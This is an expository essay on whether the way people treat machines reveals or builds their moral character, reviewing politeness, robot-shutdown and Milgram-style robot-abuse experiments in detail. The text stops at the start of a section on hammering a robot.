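# Whether the way people treat machines shapes or reveals their moral character

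## Three ways to read how someone treats a machine

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how a person's treatment of machines relates to their moral character. The acts in question include thanking a chatbot, swearing at a voice assistant and breaking a social robot, which is a robot built to respond to people as a partner would. The disagreement does not depend on whether machines can suffer. Even if kicking a robot harms nobody, it may show that the person is cruel, make them crueller, or do neither.

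Suppose a volunteer in a laboratory has finished a game with a small robot, and the researcher tells her she may switch it off. As she reaches for the button, the robot's loudspeaker plays a plea not to be switched off. She stops, then presses the button some seconds later. Researchers call the time between being allowed or told to switch a machine off and doing so "hesitation time". They have run experiments of this kind, and *Punishable AI* (Rossmy, Völkel et al., 2020), a study of how people punish robots, notes that both a robot's manner and its objections affect people's readiness to switch it off.

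On the revealing reading, the way someone treats a machine shows a disposition they already have, so the volunteer paused at the plea because she is compassionate. On the building reading, the pause matters for its effect on her. If she often heeds such pleas, or often overrides them, she strengthens a tendency that will later shape how she responds to people. On the framing reading, the pause is mainly a response to the plea, the voice and the researcher's instructions. She might have pressed the button at once if the robot had been silent or the researcher had called it a faulty appliance, so her delay is poor evidence about her character.

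### Disposition, virtue and habit

A disposition is a lasting tendency to feel and act in a certain way. An irritable man may be calm this morning, but small things anger him easily. Virtues are good dispositions, such as kindness and courage, and vices are bad ones, such as cruelty and cowardice. A habit is a way of acting that repetition has made easy to do with little thought. Habits help to form dispositions, but a person can have a habit without the matching virtue. Someone may type "please" to a chatbot every day without being particularly kind.

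Aristotle argued in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, written about 350 BCE, that nobody has moral virtue by nature. A stone falls by nature, and no amount of throwing it upwards will train it to rise. People, however, become builders by building, and Aristotle holds that they likewise become just by doing just acts and brave by doing brave ones. Some become good-tempered and others excessively angry because of how they have behaved in situations that provoke anger, and he says the habits people form from their youth make "all the difference". The building reading applies this argument to machines, so that habitually insulting a voice assistant would help make a person bad-tempered. Immanuel Kant similarly argued that cruelty to animals is wrong because it damages our conduct toward people.

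Aristotle claims that dispositions come from similar activities, but shouting at a machine may not be similar enough to shouting at a person to form the same disposition. The person shouting at a machine knows that nobody is hurt, and that knowledge is a large part of what separates a game from cruelty. Coeckelbergh (2020), in *How to Use Virtue Ethics for Thinking About the Moral Standing of Social Robots*, nevertheless holds that mistreating a robot damages the character of the person who does it, especially when it is habitual. He thinks earlier writers on virtue and technology focused too much on individuals and too little on the body and time. He draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's idea of a shared practice and the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's account of habit, and treats virtue as something people take on bodily, by performing it within a social setting. If he is right, knowing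 that a robot feels nothing may protect a person's character less than it seems to, because the body goes through much the same motions whether the target is a robot or a person. His argument is about how such habits could form, and experiments are needed to show whether they do.

Aristotle's account supports the revealing reading too. In the Standard Ebooks edition of the same book, he observes that the circumstances that form a character are also those in which it shows itself. Eating plenty and working hard make a man strong, and a strong man is best able to do both. He adds that the pleasure or pain accompanying an act is a test of character. This matters for the volunteer at the button, whose five-second delay could come from distress at the plea, amusement, or doubt about which button to press, and only distress has much to do with compassion.

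Insults call for the same caution. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, point out that the companies that make commercial voice assistants do not release users' conversations, so nobody outside those companies knows how common insults are or what users mean by them. Some people may insult an assistant as a joke, or to let off tension as they would by swearing. Those who do it as a joke may be enjoying the joke rather than the thought of anyone's pain.

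### Anthropomorphism and the media equation

The most obvious explanation of the volunteer's pause is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits such as feelings or intentions to something that is not human. On this account, she hears a plea and thinks the robot is afraid. Reeves and Nass (1996) argued in *The Media Equation* that people apply the social rules they use with one another to computers, television and other media, even without believing that these things have human traits. They tested this claim, which they called the media equation, by repeating published experiments on how people treat each other with a computer or screen in place of one of the people.

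Reeves and Nass's politeness experiment is the best-known example. People usually give kinder answers to someone who asks about his own performance than to a third party who asks the same question. To find out whether this holds for computers, Reeves and Nass invited twenty-two people with long experience of computers to a laboratory. Each sat at a machine that displayed only text and buttons, read twenty facts about Americans, and took a test. The computer then displayed a message that it had done a great job. Half of the participants evaluated the session on the same computer, and the other half on a second computer across the room. Those who stayed at the first machine gave more positive ratings on twenty of the twenty-two adjectives. Their answers also varied less, as one would expect if they were being polite.

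Afterwards all the participants said that they had not changed their answers to be polite to a computer and never would. Reeves and Nass believed them, and concluded that the politeness was automatic. They also considered whether the participants were being polite to the programmer. Nobody reported thinking of the programmer, and the people who had used two machines assumed that one person had programmed both, so concern for the programmer's feelings would not explain why they were franker at the second machine. In a further experiment, people were also franker on a paper questionnaire, as with the second computer.

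Reeves and Nass used "anthropomorphism" narrowly, to mean the mistaken belief that an object is human, which they thought was rare. In the broader sense, the word also covers calling a robot frightened without believing it is human, so the two explanations overlap more than Reeves and Nass allowed. Their finding is odd under either definition, because experienced users answered as though they could hurt a computer's feelings, yet denied having been polite to it.

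If everyone responds in this way, we can't use the response to tell kind people from unkind ones. That weakens the revealing reading and gives the framing reading a mechanism, since a few design cues are enough to trigger the behaviour. The media equation fits the building reading better. If people follow the same social rules with machines as with each other, then being rude to a machine is practice in breaking the rules that protect people.

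But the politeness result has not held up well. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the version that Nass and his co-workers published in 1994, using the original scripts. (CASA, the name of this line of research, stands for "computers are social actors".) The 1994 version had ten people in each group and reported average scores of 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on a different one. Heyselaar calculated that a study would need 128 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and recruited 132. Both groups gave an average score of 5.7.

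Heyselaar's explanation is that a computer praising its own work was novel in the early 1990s and is ordinary now. The replication cannot confirm this, because it included no newer technology for comparison, and with only ten people in each group a large difference can arise by chance. Heyselaar also suggests that participants today may have assumed that all computers share their data, and so were polite at both machines. The averages are compatible with that, since both are close to the polite score from 1994.

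Later writers disagree about how far the doubt extends. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) expects the effect to hold for chatbots because they are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) adds that the old experiments typically involved a single session with a simple machine, whereas a chatbot can keep information about a user and adapt to it. For robots, *One size fits all?* (2026) provides some direct evidence of a gap. In a task designed to measure consideration for others, people acted less considerately toward robots than toward humans, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots. These results make it hard to maintain the strong claim that people respond to all media as they do to people. The weaker claim, that simple cues can prompt social behaviour in people who know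 they are dealing with a machine, is more plausible.

### How to test each reading

If the way people treat machines reveals their character, it should match their traits or how they treat other people. Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela (2018), in *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality*, looked for such a match on Twitter. They picked forty users who had written to one of two robots with Twitter accounts, twenty of them abusively and twenty not. They collected the fifty tweets closest in time to each user's message, 2,000 in all, and counted those with abusive content, defined as anything dehumanising, from racist remarks to threats. On average, 15 per cent of the tweets were abusive among users who had abused a robot, and 3 per cent among the rest.

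This is a correlation, meaning that two things go together but the researchers changed neither. The revealing reading predicts it, but so do other accounts. Half of each user's fifty tweets came before the message to the robot and half after, so a spell of bad temper would leave the same pattern as a bad character, as Strait and colleagues acknowledge. Abusing robots might also coarsen people, which would favour the building reading, and a single figure for all fifty tweets cannot show whether the abuse or the coarseness came first. A stronger test would measure the person's traits on another day and by another method.

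Testing the building reading requires a randomised experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to treat a machine badly or well, then observe how both groups treat other people. If the groups are large enough, kind and unkind people will be spread about evenly between them, so a clear difference in later behaviour is probably an effect of how they treated the machine. This effect is called carry-over or spillover. Lima and Morisseau find little evidence that people carry their abusive manner with AI assistants over to other people, and they ask for controlled experiments combined with longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over a long period. The longitudinal studies are important because Aristotle's claim was about years of repetition from youth onward. A null result after ten minutes in a laboratory would not refute it, and a positive one might show only a passing mood.

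To test the framing reading, researchers keep the machine's behaviour the same and change the wording, story or design, with similar people in every condition. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, found that a sentence of instruction can change how people treat a machine. Fifty-six students ranked twelve items by importance for desert survival, then exchanged views on them with a computer that gave everyone identical information. The researchers told some students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and others that only their own work would count. Those who expected a shared evaluation moved their final rankings closer to the computer's suggestions and found its information friendlier. The researchers also told half of the students that they and the computer formed a "blue team", but this label had no significant effect.

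In *Media Inequality*, Shechtman and Horowitz told participants that their partner in a typed conversation was either a computer program or a person in the next room. In both cases, a computer gave scripted replies. Participants behaved differently when they believed the partner was a person, which is evidence that framing affects behavior and also a limit on the media equation, the idea that people treat computers as they treat other people.

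The experiments on politeness and on teams compare separate groups, each of which meets one version of the situation. Other studies put the same people through several versions and compare each person's responses. This removes differences between people from the comparison, so researchers need fewer participants, but earlier rounds can affect later ones. Rossmy and colleagues asked twenty people to punish a six-legged robot by scolding it, then dazzling it with a flashlight, and finally breaking its legs, always in that order. Someone's attitude to breaking a leg may therefore partly result from having already scolded and dazzled the same robot. Where the procedure allows it, researchers vary the order from person to person to separate the effect of each version from the effect of earlier rounds.

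All three readings can be true of the same act. Suppose volunteers pause for two seconds before switching off a silent robot, and for eight seconds when the robot plays a recorded plea. The plea affects people in general, as the framing reading predicts. If the volunteers who pause longest at the silent robot also pause longest at the pleading one, and their friends describe them as gentle, the pause also reveals something about them. A month of overriding pleas might shorten all the volunteers' pauses and make them slower to heed requests from people. The readings conflict only in their strong forms. For example, if a change of wording affected people so strongly that they all acted alike, character could not explain any differences in how they act.

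## Switching off a robot: the iCat and Nao experiments

At Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!*, asked people to switch off a robot that pleaded to stay on, and timed their hesitation. They wanted to know whether a clever, pleasant robot seems more alive than a dull, pushy one. They reasoned that someone who sees only a machine will switch it off without trouble as long as the owner agrees, while someone who sees it as alive will probably hesitate even then. They therefore used hesitation time to gauge how alive the robot seemed, not how kind the person was. *Good News*, an IEEE Spectrum article about the experiment, asks what it implies about people that they will permanently deactivate something they see as partly alive because an authority tells them to.

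### The iCat and the dial

The robot was the iCat, a 38-centimetre machine from Philips Research with a cat-like face that motors move into expressions such as happiness or sadness. Each participant spent eight minutes cooperating with it on Mastermind, a puzzle in which players work out a hidden combination of colours. The iCat suggested colours, and the researchers varied the quality of its suggestions by setting its puzzle-solving software to a high or low level. They also varied its manners, so that an agreeable version asked kindly whether it could make a suggestion and a disagreeable version insisted that it was its turn. Combining these variations gave four groups. In all of them, an experimenter in a second room operated the robot according to a fixed protocol, a method called "Wizard of Oz".

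Before the game, participants read that the study was meant to develop the robot's personality, that they would have to switch the robot off afterwards, and that doing so would permanently erase its memory and personality. After the game, the experimenter told them over a walkie-talkie to switch it off. The iCat immediately began to plead, saying things such as "You are not going to switch me off are you?" The switch was a dial. Turning it towards "off" slowed the robot's speech and turning it back restored the normal speed, so participants could hear the effect and reverse it. Nobody pressed them to continue, and they were free to leave the robot on.

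Every participant switched the iCat off. Bartneck and colleagues measured hesitation as the time from the order until the dial reached "off". Turning the dial took less than two seconds on average in every group, so nearly all of that time passed before anyone touched it. Hesitation averaged 34.5 seconds among people who had played with the intelligent and agreeable iCat, 17.7 for the unintelligent but agreeable one, 15.3 for the intelligent but disagreeable one, and 11.8 for the unintelligent and disagreeable one. Intelligence and agreeableness each had a statistically significant effect, meaning that a difference this large would occur by chance less than one time in twenty if the quality made no difference. Intelligence only just met that threshold (p = 0.048).

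These averages come from a small sample. The researchers recruited forty-nine people, mostly from the university, but excluded the first seven because a software error kept giving them the same puzzle. They excluded four more for irregularities, including a man who switched the robot off before he was told to. Of the remaining thirty-eight, only eight were in the group that averaged 34.5 seconds. Waits in that group varied so much that a 95 per cent interval, the range of true averages that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 15 to 54 seconds. The claim that people hesitate "three times as long" is therefore a loose estimate, and Bartneck and colleagues warned readers to treat the results with great care.

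The researchers concluded that the intelligent robot seemed more alive. Earlier work had shown that people help a computer more if it has helped them, and the researchers thought their participants were returning a favour in the same way. Sparing the robot is a favour only if switching it off is bad for it, which makes sense only if it is to some degree alive. But they had not asked anyone how alive the iCat seemed, and left that for a follow-up study. They also considered that a clever robot might look expensive, and that people are more careful with a Fabergé egg than with a chocolate one. But they argued that people about to kill a living being, such as a horse, think about taking a life before they think about money. This assumes that the participants already saw the iCat as a living being, which is the point in dispute.

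Enjoyment does not explain the longer waits. Participants said they liked playing with the unintelligent robot more than with the intelligent one, yet they switched it off sooner. The experiment also cannot show how much the pleading mattered, because the iCat pleaded in all four groups.

### Nao and the offer to switch off

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany, filled that gap in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* They used Nao, a small humanoid robot from SoftBank Robotics, which pleaded with some participants not to switch it off and made no plea to others. They told participants that they were testing a new algorithm to improve the robot's conversation. While introducing the robot, the experimenter pointed out the on/off button along with several other functions, but did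 not mention that anyone would use it.

Participants then spent about ten minutes alone with Nao. The two planned a week together, and the participant chose activities by holding up cards. Next, they played a game in which Nao asked questions such as whether the participant preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter in another room picked Nao's replies from a script. In the social version, the robot joked and talked about itself, claiming for example that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself. In the functional version, it politely recorded the answer and went on to the next question.

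After the game, the experimenter said through a loudspeaker that saving the data might take some time, and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." For half of the participants, Nao did nothing. For the other half, it cried "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not get light again. The researchers varied both the robot's manner and whether it objected, which again gave four groups, and assigned people to them at random. They recruited eighty-nine people and lost four to technical problems. Of the remaining eighty-five, fifty-six were women, nearly all were students, and the average age was about twenty-three.

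Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the objection (30 per cent) left Nao on, compared with one of the 42 people with a silent robot (2 per cent). The 95 per cent interval for the first figure runs from roughly 19 to 45 per cent, so it could easily be a fifth or two fifths in another group of students. For the silent robot, the interval reaches only to about 12 per cent. Because the two intervals do not overlap and people were randomly assigned, the objection very probably caused the difference.

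Some newspapers and websites got these results wrong. According to BGR's *Would you be able to turn off this cute robot* (2018), a little less than half of those who heard the plea refused to turn the robot off, but the study's figure was 30 per cent. According to Business Insider's *People in a new study struggled to turn off a robot*, people were much more likely to comply with the robot's request after a social conversation. Horstmann and colleagues had predicted this, but they found that the robot's earlier manner had no significant effect on whether people left it on (p = 0.24).

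Nao's manner did affect how long people waited, but in the opposite direction from the one the researchers expected. They timed people from the end of the announcement, or the end of the objection if there was one, to the first push on the button. Stopping at the first push was sensible because Nao's button is awkward. Only 36 of the 71 people who tried to switch it off managed it in one attempt, and eleven needed the experimenter's help. These times can't be compared directly with the iCat's, because Bartneck and colleagues kept the clock running while their robot was pleading.

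On average, people waited 10.0 seconds to switch off the robot when it objected and said it was afraid, and 4.7 seconds when it didn't object. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* rounded this to "twice as long", which is fair overall but leaves out a large difference between the two kinds of conversation. The objection raised the average wait from 5.1 to 6.2 seconds after a social conversation, and from 4.3 to 14.4 seconds after a functional one, in which the robot had only recorded people's answers.

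The 14.4-second average is somewhat suspect. The published averages imply that it comes from about fourteen people, so one person who waited an extra minute would have raised it by about four seconds. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the waits varied, was 15.4 seconds, which is larger than the average. Since nobody can wait less than zero seconds, a few very long waits must have pulled the average up.

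The researchers also had to leave out everyone who never pressed the button, because those people had no hesitation time. The timing data therefore include only 30 of the 43 people who heard the objection and omit the 13 whom the plea affected most. This may well have made the plea look less powerful than it was. The omission probably does not explain the gap between the social and functional robots, because similar numbers of people left each one on.

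### Order and permission

Everyone switched off the iCat, although they believed that this would erase its memory for good, while almost a third of people left Nao on. The instructions are an obvious possible explanation. Bartneck and colleagues told people to switch the robot off, once in writing and again over the walkie-talkie, whereas Horstmann and colleagues told them that they could if they liked. Leaving the iCat on meant defying the experimenter, and experiments on obedience have shown that many people find this hard. People could leave Nao on without defying anyone, and three of those who left it on gave having the choice as a reason.

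The two instructions differed less than they seem to. The experimenter who ordered the iCat's users to turn the robot off was outside the room and added no pressure after the order, although Popular Science reported that an observing scientist had forced them to do it. Many of Nao's users did not take their instruction as a free choice. On a scale from 1 for a request to 5 for a free choice, Nao's users rated the announcement 2.9 on average, with answers spread widely on both sides. In German, as in English, "you can switch it off if you like" may be a polite way of asking, which would help explain why 41 of the 42 people with a silent robot tried to switch it off.

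The experiments also differ in the robot, the country, the switch and the words of the plea, so their results cannot be attributed to the instruction alone. To isolate its effect, researchers would have to use the same robot and the same plea, and randomly assign people to an order or an offer. None of the studies described here did that, but the closest is an experiment at the University of Debrecen in Hungary, which combined Nao and a fearful plea with a plain order. For *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) recruited 114 students and analysed data from 106, none of whom had met a humanoid robot before. Each guided Nao, in English, across a board of landscape tiles. The instructions said to turn the robot off at the end. When the participant was about to do so, Nao said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

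Őrsi and colleagues counted 71 people who turned Nao off and 35 who did not, or 33 per cent. This is close to the 30 per cent in the German experiment, but it does not show that an order makes little difference, because the 35 include people who only told the experimenter that they did not know what to do. The experimenter, who was behind a partition in the same room, reassured these people that they could safely turn Nao off, and the researchers report that they then did so. In the German experiment the experimenter had claimed to be out of earshot, so an undecided person had to decide alone. The Hungarian figure is therefore an upper limit on how many people sided with the robot against the order. Őrsi's doctoral dissertation, *Ember-robot interakciók egyes pszichológiai aspektusai* (2024), describes the same third as having ignored the human instruction, which is a stronger claim than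 the procedure supports.

| Experiment | Instruction | Robot's behaviour | People who did not switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues, iCat | Order, with a warning that its memory would be lost | Pleaded | 0 of 38 |
| Horstmann and colleagues, Nao | Offer | Silent | 1 of 42 |
| Horstmann and colleagues, Nao | Offer | Pleaded | 13 of 43 |
| Őrsi and colleagues, Nao | Order | Pleaded | 35 of 106, including people who asked what to do |

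Even so, it is unlikely that all 35 were merely asking for directions, and if some refused, an order does not guarantee the unanimous compliance that Bartneck and colleagues saw. Timing may matter, since the Hungarian students got their order before the task began and the plea was the last thing they heard, while the iCat's users heard the order again moments before they had to act. The Hungarian experimenter had also told participants never to leave the robot alone, which could have made them think it fragile or valuable.

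Őrsi and colleagues tested whether people give way more readily to a robot that has been their equal. Some students and Nao took turns approving or forbidding each other's moves. Other students directed the robot without taking direction from it, and the rest only described a route to it. The researchers expected the students who had been Nao's equals to heed its plea most often, but between 29 and 36 per cent of each group left it on, a difference well within chance. The groups differed only in timing. Students who had directed the robot were quicker to turn it off and slower to spare it. Őrsi and colleagues suggest that people in charge find it hardest to accept that the robot could control them. If so, ten minutes in a role can change how easily someone makes a decision without changing what most people decide.

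### Attitudes to robots

The German results are compatible with the view that how people treat machines reveals their character, since thirteen people left a pleading Nao on while thirty others who heard the same words tried to switch it off. Horstmann and colleagues had given everyone questionnaires before the conversation. One measured negative attitudes to robots, with items such as "I would feel paranoid talking with a robot", and another measured technical affinity, which is how much a person enjoys and trusts technology.

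People with strongly negative attitudes to robots took about the same time to switch Nao off whether or not it objected, and whichever way it had talked to them. People with more favourable attitudes took longer when it objected. Horstmann and colleagues report the same pattern for technical affinity, with enthusiasts waiting longer after an objection, but the evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. Their test of whether technical affinity changed the effect of the objection gave p = 0.077, above their own threshold of 0.05.

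The Hungarian evidence on attitudes is mixed. Őrsi and colleagues found similar levels of negative attitudes to robots among students who turned Nao off and those who did not (p = 0.388). Their first statistical model, which included many traits, did not predict the decision either. They then tried smaller versions and kept the one that fitted best, in which students with more negative attitudes were more likely to turn the robot off. Choosing the best of several models raises the chance of a false positive, so this result needs to be replicated with a model fixed in advance.

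We can't learn much about moral character from either study, because neither measured it. Horstmann and colleagues did not report any test of compassion, and disliking robots is different from lacking concern for people. A compassionate nurse who finds humanoid robots creepy might switch Nao off at once, while a gadget enthusiast who has little patience for his colleagues might wait to see what it does next. Horstmann and colleagues similarly suggest that the enthusiasts in their study took longer because they were curious.

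Beliefs about minds may also affect whether people switch off a robot. Őrsi and colleagues describe an experiment by Spatola (2019) in which a person asked participants to turn off a robot while it protested. Participants who thought of the mind as separate from the body were more likely to turn it off. This suggests that two equally kind people could behave differently because only one of them thinks a machine could have a mind.

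### What a pause measures

Horstmann and colleagues asked the fourteen people who left Nao on, including the one whose robot had been silent, to write down why. Some gave several reasons. Eight felt sorry for the robot, and six did not want to act against its will. Two wondered whether they could go on interacting with it, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the robot's objection. A 21-year-old man wrote that fear is a strong emotion and that a good human does not want to make anything or anyone feel it. He plainly saw his decision as reflecting the kind of person he was or wanted to be.

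His answer is the best evidence in any of these experiments that the way people treat machines reveals their character, but it is one person's account of himself, written afterwards. People are not always right about why they acted, as the politeness experiment by Reeves and Nass suggested. The researchers also published only the reasons for leaving Nao on, so readers cannot tell whether the thirty people who switched it off felt sorry for it too. If many of them did, compassion would not explain why the two groups acted differently.

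Compassion does not explain the timings well. If people paused because they cared about the robot, they should have paused longest over the one they liked best. They liked the social Nao better than the functional one, but they waited longest to switch off the functional one. People who liked the robot more reported more stress in a questionnaire afterwards, but they did not wait longer. In this experiment, feeling bad about switching off a robot and being slow to do it seem to be separate things.

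Horstmann and colleagues attribute the long waits to surprise. They suggest that people needed time to make sense of a sudden plea not to be left in the dark from a robot that had talked impersonally, whereas the jokes and personal stories of the social version had prepared people for such an outburst. This is a reasonable guess, but they made it after the result contradicted their prediction, and they did not measure surprise during the pause. The Hungarian interviews give it some support, since 47 per cent of the students described surprise. The interviewers listed fourteen kinds of feeling, none of which was pity or compassion, although a quarter of the students mentioned fear and another quarter uncertainty.

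Participants could hesitate to switch off a robot because they are unsure about the task, even if they feel nothing for it. When the robot pleads with them, they may wonder whether the plea is part of the test, whether the robot has a fault, or whether pressing the button will spoil the data. One of Nao's users had forgotten how to switch it off.

Őrsi and colleagues found that students were more likely to leave Nao on if they reported more tension about its plea or had felt less comfortable with the robot. But the tension scale included a question about whether they had been unsure about turning Nao off. The researchers had counted unsure people among those who did not turn it off, so part of the link with tension is built into the method. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the tense students froze or gave in to the frightened robot's plea.

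Respect for a stated wish is different from pity, since a person can feel either without the other. The six people who mentioned the robot's will may have been following the ordinary rule that you do not override a "no" without a good reason. Nao's plea combined a request with an expression of fear, so the experiment cannot separate respect from pity. Testing a robot that asked to stay on to finish a calculation, or one that whimpered but made no request, would help separate the two.

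For the people who did switch the robot off, hesitation time is even harder to interpret, because a quick press need not be callous. Bartneck told Popular Science that today's robots do not care and have no intelligence that would justify keeping them on, and that people should not be fooled by science fiction. Anyone who shares that view has no reason to wait, however kind they are. The experimenters scripted the iCat's pleas, and a participant who realized this would have been right to ignore them. A person who waits thirty seconds before pressing has not necessarily shown more compassion than one who presses at once, and may only have needed longer to reach the same conclusion.

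Hesitation does show that the plea affected people. In the Hungarian experiment, even the quickest group took eight seconds on average to decide, according to Őrsi's dissertation, while people with a silent Nao in the German experiment needed only four or five. The framing reading explains this easily. A single sentence from a loudspeaker changed what students did, and it had the most effect on those whose earlier conversation had given them no reason to expect it. None of the experiments tests the building reading, since each participant switched off one robot once and nobody looked at how they treated people afterwards. Horstmann and colleagues did propose a longer study in which some people would switch a robot off every time they finished with it.

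### An ordinary shutdown

Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, studied how people interpret an ordinary shutdown, in which the robot does not plead. They used an industrial robot arm with no face or voice. Forty students at Reichman University in Israel sorted screws by length for about two minutes while the arm leaned over the table and appeared to follow what they were doing. The researcher then asked them to press the power switch to "prevent overheating". For half of the students, all the motors cut out at once, as usually happens when a robot shuts down, and the arm collapsed. For the other half, the arm folded slowly inwards before the motors went off, in a movement designed to look like falling asleep.

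The researchers then interviewed the students, first asking them to describe their experience. Of the twenty who had seen the sudden collapse, seventeen used negative words such as "dying" or "lifeless", and three spoke more neutrally. Eleven of the twenty described an unpleasant reaction to the collapse, and one called it tragic. Of those who had seen the slow fold, three used negative words and seventeen spoke more neutrally. The researchers had matched the groups on gender and on negative attitudes to robots, so the movement very probably caused the difference.

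Oberlender and Erel say that every participant anthropomorphised the arm, but not all of their examples support this. They counted "I thought it broke down for a moment" as a negative interpretation, although machines do break down. People also say that a phone has died without believing that it was alive. The students had just watched the arm nod and lean towards them, so they may have guessed that the researchers hoped for a social description, as Oberlender and Erel acknowledge.

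The ratings raise a difficulty for Bartneck and colleagues' argument that people hesitate to switch off a robot because it seems alive, which implies that a more lifelike robot should be harder to switch off. Students rated the arm that fell asleep as more lifelike, likeable and intelligent than the arm that collapsed, yet they found its shutdown easier to accept. What people think switching off does to the robot may matter as much as whether it seems alive. The iCat's users read that it would lose its memory and personality for ever, and Nao said that it might never get light again. If the researchers had told them that the robot would merely sleep until the next visitor arrived, the same people might have pressed the button sooner without being any less kind.

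## Told to shock or smash a robot

Before the Eindhoven study in which people switched off the iCat, researchers there had asked people to give electric shocks to one robot and to break another with a hammer. Obeying these orders is harder to excuse than pressing a power switch, because people can't easily think of a smashed robot as asleep. If the way people treat machines reveals their character, we might expect such orders to separate kind people from callous ones.

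For the shocks, the researchers borrowed a procedure from Stanley Milgram, a psychologist who ran experiments on obedience at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. Milgram told his volunteers that he was studying how punishment affects learning. Each volunteer, as the teacher, tested a learner on pairs of words and was told to give him an electric shock for every mistake, raising the voltage each time. The learner was an actor who received no shocks but, in most versions, protested more and more desperately. If a volunteer wanted to stop, the experimenter urged him to go on. In the best-known result, 26 of 40 people, or 65 per cent, continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

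That figure varied greatly with the set-up. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 volunteers, and calculated that 43.6 per cent reached the maximum. When the learner sat in the same room, 16 of 40 reached it. When the volunteer only read out the words and somebody else gave the shocks, 37 of 40 continued to the end. When volunteers could choose the voltage themselves, one of 40 went to 450 volts.

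### The Lego robot

Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues (2005), in *Robot Abuse*, repeated the same-room version with a Lego robot as the learner. They told twenty university students and employees that the robot had a new emotional learning algorithm sensitive to electricity. Each participant sat facing the robot, with a console wired to it, and taught it twenty word combinations. For every mistake, the participant had to give the robot a shock 15 volts stronger than the last, even if the robot refused to continue. As the voltage rose, the robot shook its arms harder and said in a synthesised voice that its circuits could not handle the voltage and that the shocks were hurting it. The experimenter stayed in the room and urged anyone who wanted to stop to continue, up to three times.

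All twenty participants went to 450 volts. The researchers report that participants showed compassion for the robot, but that the experimenter's urging was always enough to keep them going. The researchers do not say how many showed compassion or how they recognised it. They conclude that people have fewer concerns about abusing robots than about abusing humans, and that the media equation therefore has limits.

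With only twenty participants and no refusals, the 95 per cent interval for the true refusal rate among such students and employees runs from zero to about 17 per cent. If 17 per cent would refuse, a group of twenty would contain no refuser about 2.4 per cent of the time (0.83 multiplied by itself twenty times), which is roughly the cutoff for that interval. If one person in ten would refuse, a group of twenty would still contain no refuser about one time in eight.

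Even 17 per cent is far below the 60 per cent who stopped in Milgram's same-room version, so the small sample does not explain the difference. But Bartneck and his co-workers did not run their own version with a human in the robot's place. They compared people at a Dutch technical university in 2005 with members of the American public in the early 1960s, and some of the Dutch participants may have heard of Milgram. The story about the algorithm may also have mattered, because participants could reasonably have taken the shocks for a teaching signal and the robot's complaints for part of the program.

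### A virtual woman who protests

*A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment at University College London in which all the participants knew that the learner was computer-generated and that the shocks were not real. They sat in a virtual-reality room where projectors displayed a life-sized woman behind a window. Twenty-three people saw and heard her throughout. She protested, shouted that she wanted the experiment to stop, and slumped forward at the second-last of twenty shocks. Another eleven saw her only at the start, after which she answered in text and made no protest.

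All eleven people in the text group gave every shock. Of the twenty-three who could see and hear her, seventeen gave all twenty and six stopped early, three of them with one shock left. When the researchers asked afterwards whether participants had wanted to stop, twelve of the twenty-three said yes, compared with one of the eleven.

The researchers also measured heart rate and skin conductance, which rises as people sweat. Skin conductance was higher among people who could see the woman, mainly during the later shocks, when she showed the most distress. This group's average heart rate rose from 70 beats a minute at rest to 78 at the end. In the text group it rose from 78 to 82 when the questions began, then fell to 79. Both groups made the same movements and heard the same buzz, so the movements and the buzz probably don't explain the difference.

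Near the end, the woman stared at the participant and did not answer a question, which the rules counted as a mistake. People who could see her waited a median of 23 seconds before declaring the answer wrong, compared with 7 seconds in the text group, and eight of them repeated the question. Two participants admitted stressing the correct answers to help her. Some said they could continue only by reminding themselves that nothing was really happening.

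Milgram's volunteers are often said to have entered an "agentic state", in which a person attends only to the authority and is insensitive to the victim. Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018), in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, note that most criticism of this view rests on indirect or anecdotal evidence. The waiting times are stronger evidence against it, because they show that many people who kept giving shocks were plainly attending to the woman.

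| Experiment | Learner | Experimenter's response to people who wanted to stop | Gave the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milgram, same room | Actor | Urged them to continue | 16 of 40 |
| Bartneck and colleagues | Lego robot | Urged them to continue, up to three times | 20 of 20 |
| Slater and colleagues, seen and heard | Virtual woman | Recommended continuing, but said they could stop | 17 of 23 |
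| Slater and colleagues, text only | Virtual woman | Recommended continuing, but said they could stop | 11 of 11 |

The virtual woman's human appearance may not be why she moved people more than the Lego robot did. As the table shows, the London experimenter reminded people that they were free to leave, while the Dutch experimenter pressed them to stay, which could also explain the difference. Haslam and his co-authors list how directive the experimenter was among eight factors that changed how many of Milgram's volunteers obeyed.

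In the London study, Slater and colleagues excluded a participant who had stopped after only five shocks. Including that person would bring the number who stopped to seven of 24. The study also cannot show whether the sight of the woman or her protests caused the stress, because the text group had neither.

### Hammering a Microbug

Everyone in the Lego experiment had gone as far as the console allowed, and Bartneck and Hu (2008), in *Exploring the abuse of robots*, suspected that some might have gone further. They therefore described that experiment alongside another in which people had to destroy the robot, which Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues (2007) had first reported in *To kill a mockingbird robot*.

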